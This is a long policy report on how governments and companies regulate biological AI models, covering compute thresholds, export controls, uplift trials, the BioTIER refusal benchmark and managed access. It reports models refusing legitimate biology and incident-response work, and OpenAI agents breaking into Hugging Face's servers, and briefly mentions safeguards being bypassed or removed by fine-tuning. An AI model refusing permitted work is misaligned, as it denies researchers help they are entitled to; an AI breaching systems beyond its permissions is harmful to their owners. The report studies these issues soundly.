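| Place | Main rules for AI models | Who has to comply | Do they cover specialised biological models? | Can officials stop a release? |
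|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No general AI law; export controls on particular models | Companies that receive an order | Only if the government singles one out | Yes for hosted models, though the legal basis is unsettled |
| California, New York and Illinois | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Large frontier developers | Almost never | No; the laws rely on disclosure |
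| European Union | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Anyone who supplies such models in the EU | Disputed | Yes, if the model counts as general-purpose |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | Nobody | No | Neither of the government's AI bodies for this field can |
| China | Ethics review; draft export controls | Organisations doing risky AI research; exporters of listed technologies | Sometimes | A committee can refuse a project, and the state could refuse an export licence |

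### Thresholds based on computing power

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data and 10²⁶ for most other models, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. A developer whose model exceeded its threshold had to report its plans, how it protected the weights, and how it tested the model for dangerous abilities. The developer did not need permission, so it could still publish the weights after filing the report.

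President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences. Without the lower threshold, the order would have covered almost no biological models. Both thresholds were temporary, to be used until the Commerce Secretary defined which models had to be reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal reporting requirement has replaced it.

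Computing power is an attractive measure for a regulator because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an official can check it against hardware records without knowing any biology. The EU and California both use it, with different cut-offs.

| Threshold | RFdiffusion (about 2 × 10²⁰) | AlphaFold 3 (about 1.4 × 10²³) | ESM3-large (about 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³: the 2023 US order, for biological sequence models | Below | Above | Above |
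| 10²³: EU guideline for a general-purpose model, which must also generate language, images or video | Below | Above, but may fail the second condition | Above, but may fail the second condition |
| 10²⁵: EU presumption of systemic risk | Below | Below | Below |
| 10²⁶: California's definition of a frontier model | Below | Below | Below |

Training compute is a poor guide to danger. RFdiffusion is arguably more hazardous than AlphaFold 3, yet it is below every compute threshold. A compute rule also does not account for training data, so it would treat two models that used the same computing power alike, even if one learned about crop enzymes and the other learned how viruses evade antibodies.

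A threshold on training also misses later changes to a model. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used for the original training, and it restored some of Evo 2's ability with human viruses. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a fairly small model fine-tuned on detailed genomic data can design new viruses that infect bacteria.

The wording of the 2023 order left another gap. A company that trained a large model on both ordinary text and a great deal of DNA data could have argued that its data were not "primarily" biological, so only the 10²⁶ threshold applied.

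Any fixed cut-off also goes out of date. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) supported 10²³ operations as one trigger for scrutiny but warned that officials would have to keep revising it, because better algorithms and chips may reduce the computing power needed for the same abilities. If better methods halved the requirement every year, someone could match a model trained with 10²⁴ operations using fewer than 10²³ within four years.

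The Center proposed two further triggers: a developer's claim that its model has a capability of concern, and training on highly sensitive biological data. Claims are easy to check because scientists advertise what their models can do, although a rule based on claims would reward developers who said less. The Center also wanted developers of models that generate protein or genome sequences to test how well the models predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. ProteinGym already has 217 sets of laboratory measurements, so a small academic group could probably afford the test.

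### Federal testing is voluntary

Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The two biosecurity policies the White House issued in 2026 mainly bind federally funded scientists and the companies that sell them DNA. Neither restricts a developer merely for building or publishing a model, unless a country of concern is involved.

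The main federal testing body is a small centre within NIST, the federal standards institute. The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do.

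Companies choose whether to take part in testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that nobody in the companies or the federal government has to act on the results. The testing has also focused on language models. Pannu (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that biological AI models and autonomous laboratory systems had "not received the same treatment".

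The centre's first benchmark with the company Scale AI, released in October 2026, has the same limit. It is useful for chatbots but not for models that work only with protein or DNA sequences. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which answered most questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. NIST also runs a consortium with a group on chemical and biological security, but the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

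By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that political appointees could mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think being close to the president could bring the centre more money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Outside biologists can't judge how good the centre's testing is while its reports stay private.

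### The export-control order of June 2026

The strongest federal action against an AI model so far came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department's testing centre did not impose them, and Transformer reports that it was only marginally involved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order required Anthropic to stop all use by foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

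The government, worried about cyberattacks, acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Two weeks later the department let selected US organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases.

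The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI did so, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers".

Officials could try the same approach with a model that was too capable in virology, but it is uncertain whether a court would uphold it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export law deals with goods, software and technical information that cross a border, whereas Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States. Officials and companies have not settled whether answering a foreign customer's question counts as an export.

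This approach would work badly for most biological AI tools. US export rules generally exclude software and technology that the owner has published, and academic groups publish most of these tools. Officials would have to learn about an unusually dangerous model before its release, but no one is required to tell them. Companies can't easily prepare for such orders either, because the government did not publish in advance a test that a model could pass.

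### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed many alternatives. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has a 15-page appendix on bills about biosecurity and AI, but few of them would directly restrict a biological tool.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the requirement would depend on computing power, so a threshold designed for the largest chatbots would leave out even ESM3-large. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes a separate bill on AI risk management and security, which three Democratic senators led by Mark Warner introduced in October 2026.

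Two House members have drafted the Great American AI Act, which would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft lost most of its Democratic support because it would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic has published a proposal that would require frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. Both plans apply only to frontier developers, so neither would require anything of a university group with a small protein model.

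Pannu's proposal fits biological tools better. She asked Congress to let the federal testing centre define the narrow group of biological models that could cause large-scale harm, and to have it review the definition at least every six months. Test results would then determine the safeguards. For example, the rules might forbid publishing the code or weights of a model that could design many kinds of working viruses.

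Under this plan, a small laboratory and a large company would have to answer the same question about what their model can do. The plan would probably require many more biologists than the centre can hire with $10 million a year. It would also give an office exposed to political pressure power over what academics may publish, so Congress would have to protect the office's independence first. Bills that have not passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the new Congress begins.

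### Three states regulate the largest developers

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) compares them. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York requires reports within 72 hours and can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

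California's law requires Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to explain publicly how they handle catastrophic risks, including biological weapons. Most specialised models fall outside California's and New York's laws because of thresholds for revenue and computing power. New York's duties and California's main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California also counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Google's parent company easily passes the revenue test, but AlphaFold 3's training used only about 1/700 of the computing threshold.

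It makes sense to exempt small developers from some duties. An annual audit could easily cost more than the roughly $10,000 it took to train RoseTTAFold. A short notice to the state before publishing the weights of a model trained on pathogen data would cost very little, but none of the three laws was written for such models.

### Does Europe's AI Act cover a protein model?

The EU's AI Act mainly sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for others, including some in hiring, policing and medical devices. Neither list includes designing a protein in a research laboratory.

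A separate part of the Act applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation and share information with regulators, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, including biological risk. These duties began in August 2025.

A biological model could fall outside the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is the exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research. Many academic tools probably qualify for it, however capable they are. Hopkins (2025) argues in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* that ESM3-large does not qualify, because it also has commercial uses. The exemption depends on the developer's purpose, which has little effect on how easily a stranger could misuse the weights.

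The second is the definition of "general-purpose". Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training ESM3-large took ten times that many operations, but the model generates proteins rather than language, images or video.

Hopkins suggests two ways to bring ESM3-large into scope. The Commission could decide that protein sequences are a language, since the guidelines don't require the language to be human. Or it could use a clause for models that don't meet the normal test but show "significant generality" and can do many different tasks. ESM3-large works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins, so it can do much more than one task.

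The second route seems stronger because it depends on what the model can do and avoids an argument about a metaphor. But it is unclear whether a model can be general if everything it does concerns proteins. Hopkins would also include narrow tools whose outputs other tools can use, since a chain of them may do more than any one alone. Much ordinary scientific software fits that description, so a regulator who accepted it would have trouble explaining what "general-purpose" excluded.

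*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) still found the EU AI Act's wording ambiguous. It examined how ESM3 could contribute at different stages of a biological threat and concluded that providers of such models should have to assess and reduce the risk.

Even if the Commission counted ESM3-large as general-purpose, the strictest duties would not automatically apply. The Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵ operations, ten times what ESM3-large used. The Commission can designate smaller models individually, and the criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. Hopkins wants clearer guidelines on which biological models count as general-purpose, because case-by-case judgments could be inconsistent and could leave a model unregulated if nobody brought it to the Commission's attention. The Commission wrote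 the guidelines and could clarify them without new legislation, so that developers would at least know whether they need to prepare.

### What Europe requires of general-purpose models

For models that clearly pose systemic risk, such as the leading chatbots, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how to comply with the AI Act. According to European Commission (2025) guidance, the Code's Safety and Security chapter describes current best practice for managing these risks. The Code covers biological accidents and attacks, including the possibility that a model might help more people attempt an attack or make one much more destructive. Companies can decline to sign the Code, but they still have to comply with the Act, and the Commission will take the Code into account when it judges their alternative methods.

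GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) finds that companies keep considerable discretion over how they test for biological risk and what they report. Their methods, baselines and formats differ, so an official who reads two companies' reports may be unable to tell which model is more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's members have the same trouble comparing their own thresholds.

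GovAI also finds that companies have mostly tested the versions they offer to the public, and have tested trusted-access versions less consistently. The trusted-access versions seem to need testing more, because they give a vetted biologist using Mythos or Rosalind more help with sensitive work than a member of the public gets. An insider or someone with a stolen account would get the same help, and a test of the public version, with its filters on, can't show how much that person could learn. Vetting reduces the number of people who might misuse the model, but a regulator still needs to know how much the model could help those who remain.

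Evaluating trusted access is therefore one of GovAI's five priorities. GovAI would also have companies:

- monitor biological risks after release and report incidents;
- report how well their safeguards withstand misuse;
- name the response that each capability threshold triggers;
- report in a standard format how much a model helps people with biological tasks.

The third of these would be a real change for Anthropic, which no longer promises to hold back a model that reaches its higher biological threshold. GovAI says some of its nine recommendations depend on new guidance or a revised Code, so the EU's AI Office cannot require all of them yet.

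The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. It has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is developing the biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). GovAI is also in the consortium, so it has a stake in the testing it recommends. Independent tests would still give officials results to compare with the companies' reports.

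Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Companies do not need approval before release, so the Commission would normally act afterwards. Acting after release could work for a hosted model, but not for weights that people had already downloaded.

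The DNA screening in the EU's proposed Biotech Act might stop a dangerous design from becoming a physical organism, even if the AI Act does not cover the model that produced it.

### Britain tests models and builds defences

The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models and has far more money and staff than its American counterpart. It found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic listed when they released GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. But Transformer notes that the institute has no direct regulatory powers. A company could refuse to give it a model, or release one that had done badly in its tests.

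The Institute does have influence. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its findings inform regulators and the national cybersecurity agency. Companies also have a practical reason to cooperate, because the Institute finds problems they missed. That reason is weaker for an academic who builds a biological tool and has no product to protect.

In October 2026 the government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation. Its first tasks are to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to the announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. The government has not announced any power for the Lab to inspect a model or forbid its release.

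The government is providing £100 million for the Lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly as computing, model credits and access to restricted models, and Google DeepMind will collaborate on research. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes the Lab as part of a British effort to be an "honest broker" between countries that build AI and those that regulate it strictly. Company support is not a major problem for an organisation that works on vaccines, but it would become one if ministers later asked the Lab to judge its sponsors' models, because up to two-thirds of its initial support could come from those companies.

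The Lab will also help the UK's medicines regulator prepare rules for medicines designed with AI. The regulator can keep an unsafe drug off the market, but it has no authority over the AI model used to design it.

### China's draft export controls

China already requires ethics committees to review some AI research. It also plans to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Officials have not yet written those standards, so it is unclear whether the rules for protein models will differ from those for chatbots.

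The export controls are more definite. In October 2026 China proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the commerce ministry wants to prevent misuse, among other aims, and says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. A biological model would need a licence only if it involved one of the listed technologies. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of those technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

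The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese company might therefore need a licence to install a protein-design model on a partner's computers in Singapore, but could sell the partner hosted access to the same model without one. The American order of June 2026, by contrast, restricted hosted access. The Chinese rule has some logic as a way to control misuse, because the host keeps control of the model.

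Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, while new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Depending on how officials apply this, they might see some open models before anyone abroad could download them. American, European and British regulators do not get this early look at most biological tools. But a simplified licence might not involve any biological review, and a Chinese laboratory could still publish a dangerous model if it used none of the 23 technologies.

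## Do restrictions work, and what do they cost researchers?

Companies and governments restrict scientific AI models because they think some of these models could help people cause harm they otherwise couldn't. Several groups have tested this by giving volunteers AI models and measuring how much their performance improves. There is less evidence on how well the restrictions work, and very little on how much they burden researchers.

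### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus used in gene therapy. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials they needed.

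Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

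This result isn't strong evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, at least with those models, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

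How the volunteers used the models may also have affected the results. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because video shows hand movements better than text. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. More skilled users might have got more help from the same models, although the volunteers who used AI most did no better at growing cells.

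The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make these models, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. Hong and colleagues also registered their main measure in advance and kept the assessors from knowing which participants had used AI, so the industry funding is a fairly minor concern.

### Novices at a computer

AI helped much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Ten novices from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer computational tasks. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

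Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI also outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't mean that AI gave the novices a virologist's expertise.

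On one long virology task, the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task. If so, much of the benefit elsewhere may have come from finding the right source rather than reasoning about it. Their explanation is only a guess, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

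On most tests, the best AI model working alone beat the novices who were using AI, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the novices judged poorly when to rely on an answer, although they generally deferred to the models a good deal. The gap between what a model can do alone and what a beginner can do with it could therefore shrink as people get used to AI, or as agents need less direction.

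### Why the findings differ

The two trials used mostly the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the difference between their results comes mainly from the tasks. A person answering a question on a screen is finished once the answer is right, but laboratory work also involves many steps done by hand, and one contaminated dish can undo a week of it.

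The user's background probably matters too. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared volunteers with more and less background in biology, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Neither trial provides much evidence about capable graduate students, who are closer to the person Anthropic describes in its lower threshold.

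Model generation does help explain why an earlier review was so sceptical. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They found four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack:

- One study gave about a dozen students AI models and reported a serious danger, but had no comparison group using the internet alone.
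- A RAND study of 45 people found no significant benefit from AI.
- An OpenAI study of 100 people, half of them with biology PhDs, also found no significant benefit.
- Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail for others to judge it.

Peppin and colleagues were right that this was weak evidence for new laws. But the models named in the review, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now far behind the leading ones, so it can't show whether today's models are safe. Several of its authors worked at Cohere, and one at Mistral. Both companies develop AI models and might have to comply with any new rules.

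Their main argument has held up better than their conclusion. Getting information is only an early stage of an attack, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge and computer work, and Hong and colleagues tested laboratory skill with the materials supplied. No published experiment covers the whole process.

Peppin and colleagues also doubted that biological tools were reliable enough to be dangerous. For example, AlphaFold's predicted structures had worked less well in drug design than structures measured in the laboratory. The 2025 National Academies report gave a reason to expect such limits. AI could master chess because programmers knew all the rules, but most of biology's underlying rules are unknown, so biological tools have to learn from large amounts of data and should be weak where good data are scarce. Both assessments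 came out before researchers used the Evo models to design complete, working bacteriophage genomes, so they may understate what the tools can do now.

Trials lag behind the models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model that was 21 months old on publication. Hong and colleagues were quicker, but the models they tested are now well over a year old. Anthropic says its own assessments show that Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious actor. Steph Guerra of RAND said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Both claims could be true, since a model can help an attacker without making a pandemic weapon possible.

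Newer human trials are small. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection compared plans that novices wrote with Beam and with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the Beam users scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Even a much larger trial of this kind could show only that Beam adds little to the risk from Kimi K3, which might itself be dangerous. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

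The risk therefore seems real but uneven. There is good evidence that AI helps beginners with biology on a computer, weak evidence of modest help in the laboratory, and no public trial that shows how much the newest models help trained people. The evidence justifies some precautions, but its gaps make it hard to say how strict they should be.

### Restricting data and weights

Leaving viral data out of training weakened ESM3 and Evo 2 on virus-related tasks, although later training can restore part of that ability. It also makes a model less useful for designing vaccines, and there seems to be no estimate of how much useful work this has prevented. The National Academies worried about this loss of usefulness because the most competitive AI models learn from all the data available. Their report urged US agencies to fund more public biological datasets for AI.

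Restrictions built into open-weight language models are less durable. In an interview with RAND, Guerra said her team tested several of these models in 2026 and found that their abilities were close to those of the leading hosted models, but that their safeguards gave little lasting protection once someone had the weights. She added that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack.

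Developers of open-weight models rarely check for these risks. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four of the testing practices they proposed, and most followed none.

Open models also limit what restricting a hosted model can achieve. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*. If the gap is similar in biology, restricting a new hosted model delays wide access to its abilities by only a few months. That delay could still be valuable if DNA suppliers and health agencies used it to prepare.

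### Counting missed refusals and needless ones

A model that refuses every biology question would be safe but useless, so a fair test has to count both kinds of mistake. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, does this with 542 questions written by 15 specialists with PhDs. Marshall and colleagues sorted the questions into three domains:

| Domain | Questions | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
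|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous information | Nobody, apart from specially vetted biosecurity evaluators |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Research knowledge that someone could misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to risky subjects | Everyone |

The researchers asked each model each question ten times. Three other AI models judged whether each reply contained what the question asked for, unless the developer's filter had blocked the question. An incomplete answer with a warning still counted as an answer. One score measures how often a model refused questions from the top two domains, and the other how often it answered the harmless ones.

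Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers, then retested four of them on 2 July 2026. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2%, then 68.0% in July | About 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2%, then 52.3% in July | About 98% or more |
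| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5%, then 73.5% in July | About 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (open weights) | 47.1% | About 98% or more |

The most cautious models were also the most likely to refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost one in four, mostly those close to risky subjects. But better safeguards don't have to block this many harmless questions. Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards between the two tests, and the model then refused far more risky questions while answering almost as many harmless ones as before.

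No open-weight model refused half of the risky questions, and the lowest refusal rate was 5.6%. Marshall and colleagues also found one subject that most models failed to recognise as dangerous. They did not name it, but say the finding could help developers fix the gap.

SecureBio describes needless refusal as a problem in only a minority of models, which is fair for students and the general public but too optimistic for professional biologists. BioTIER counts it as correct when a model refuses to answer the public's questions from the middle domain, which make up 37% of the questions that models should refuse. A model that refuses these questions scores higher, even though it also refuses a virologist without trusted access who asks one for her work. The score for harmless questions therefore leaves out much of the burden on the people who most need help with this kind of biology.

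BioTIER also can't show whether an answer would be accurate or useful to an attacker. Its questions are direct, so it doesn't test how well safeguards work against someone determined to get round them. Companies test that separately. OpenAI, for example, has a $50,000 bounty programme for vetted people who find weaknesses in its biology safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, almost 90% of the novices who used AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. They were answering test questions rather than planning an attack, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Still, the safeguards on mid-2025 models evidently did little to slow them down.

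### What researchers lose

The best-documented harm to researchers is blocked work. *Five Things* (2026), a biodefence newsletter, reported in July that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from helping with relevant work. Even after Anthropic refined the model's biology safeguards in August, it said the model still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development. These users could still turn to an Opus model, so they lost only the extra help Fable could have given. Anthropic's 85% cut in redirections is an improvement, but the company gave no absolute numbers, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate requests it still redirects.

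Restrictions can also hinder people defending against an attack. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to investigate with leading closed models. The models' guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A public health laboratory studying a new virus could have the same problem, since its questions would resemble an attacker's. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar point in July when they urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Some of these companies also profit from open models.

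There is little evidence beyond such cases. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) noted that researchers had no shared evidence base for comparing how models refuse legitimate biology questions. BioTIER has since supplied part of one. There still appears to be no representative survey of biologists on how often AI models refuse them, what they do next, or whether they abandon the work.

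Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have published how long biologists wait for trusted access or how many applicants they reject. Some controlled-access databases have kept scientists waiting for months, while All of Us approves people much faster, so the wait depends partly on how the process is designed. A company could publish its median waiting time without revealing anything about its safeguards.

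Restrictions also make results harder to reproduce. A scientist who downloads a model's weights can run the same version years later, but the developer of a hosted model can change it at any time. Three of the four models that Marshall and colleagues retested had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points within weeks. If a published analysis depended on GPT-5.5 or Gemini answering a borderline question, another laboratory might get a refusal the following month. Users of Fable and Mythos lost all access to the models for part of June, when the US government imposed export controls. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording the exact model version and saving its answers, but they can't use saved answers to test a new question. Nobody seems to have counted how many published results have become impossible to repeat.

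Restrictions also affect safety research. The trial by Hong and colleagues used hosted models without their safety classifiers, so an independent group that wanted to repeat it with current models would probably need the companies' agreement. Those companies would then help decide who gets to measure the risk of their products.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The National Academies found that many researchers already lacked the data, computing power and training to make full use of AI in biology. Restricted access adds another obstacle.

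Companies have taken steps to lower the price for researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for research laboratories and credits of up to $50,000 per project. A principal investigator (the scientist who heads a laboratory) at an academic or non-profit institution must sign up for the plan and can then add their team, so a junior researcher can't join if their supervisor isn't interested. Any researcher may apply for the credits.

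Evidence from poorer countries is mostly anecdotal. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic complains that models refuse ordinary biomedical questions and fears that trusted access will favour selected institutions. The academic says the problem is especially serious for scientists in Brazil and similar countries. One complaint can't show how common the problem is, but the worry is reasonable because the security requirements for trusted access favour rich institutions.

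NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) says that large AI companies' growing investment in biology could speed up progress but shift innovation from universities to industry. Restrictions might add to this shift in the longer term, because a company's own scientists don't have to apply to an outsider to use its best model. Nobody has separated this effect from the advantage of having more money and computers.

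### Has managed access prevented any harm?

Nobody has shown that managed access has stopped an attack. It may have, but biological attacks are rare, and a person who gives up after a refusal usually leaves no evidence of what they intended. The lack of a known AI-assisted attack doesn't show that restrictions work, because there might have been none without them.

The closest thing to evidence is a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts, according to CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). Anthropic described five cases in detail, all involving working scientists who had evaded its location restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. One wanted help with a grant application to study how changes to the chikungunya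 virus affect its spread and its ability to escape immunity. Anthropic closed the accounts but could not tell whether the scientists meant any harm.

Other scientists disagree about how alarming the cases are. According to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, the virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology. Researchers often study mutations that already occur in nature to understand how a virus causes disease. But Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one platform's users included virologists with links to military institutions.

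Hiding one's location is weak evidence of bad intent when a company excludes whole regions, because an honest scientist in one of them may have no permitted way to use the model. Hiding the purpose of the research is more suspicious, though an honest scientist might also do it after too many needless refusals. The five cases could therefore be successes for the restrictions or examples of them hindering honest scientists, and Anthropic doesn't have enough information to say which.

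The cases show one clear advantage of hosted models. The company could see the activity, investigate it and tell the government, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model. But closing an account may not achieve much by itself. In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson quotes Anthropic's admission that one banned operator was back within days.

According to RAND (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop an individual with little money or skill, but a well-funded group can often find another way. RAND therefore recommends nine measures that work together, including DNA screening, monitoring of AI use and a rapid response to outbreaks. RAND's judgement about how attackers behave is sensible, but RAND has not measured how much each of the nine would reduce the risk.

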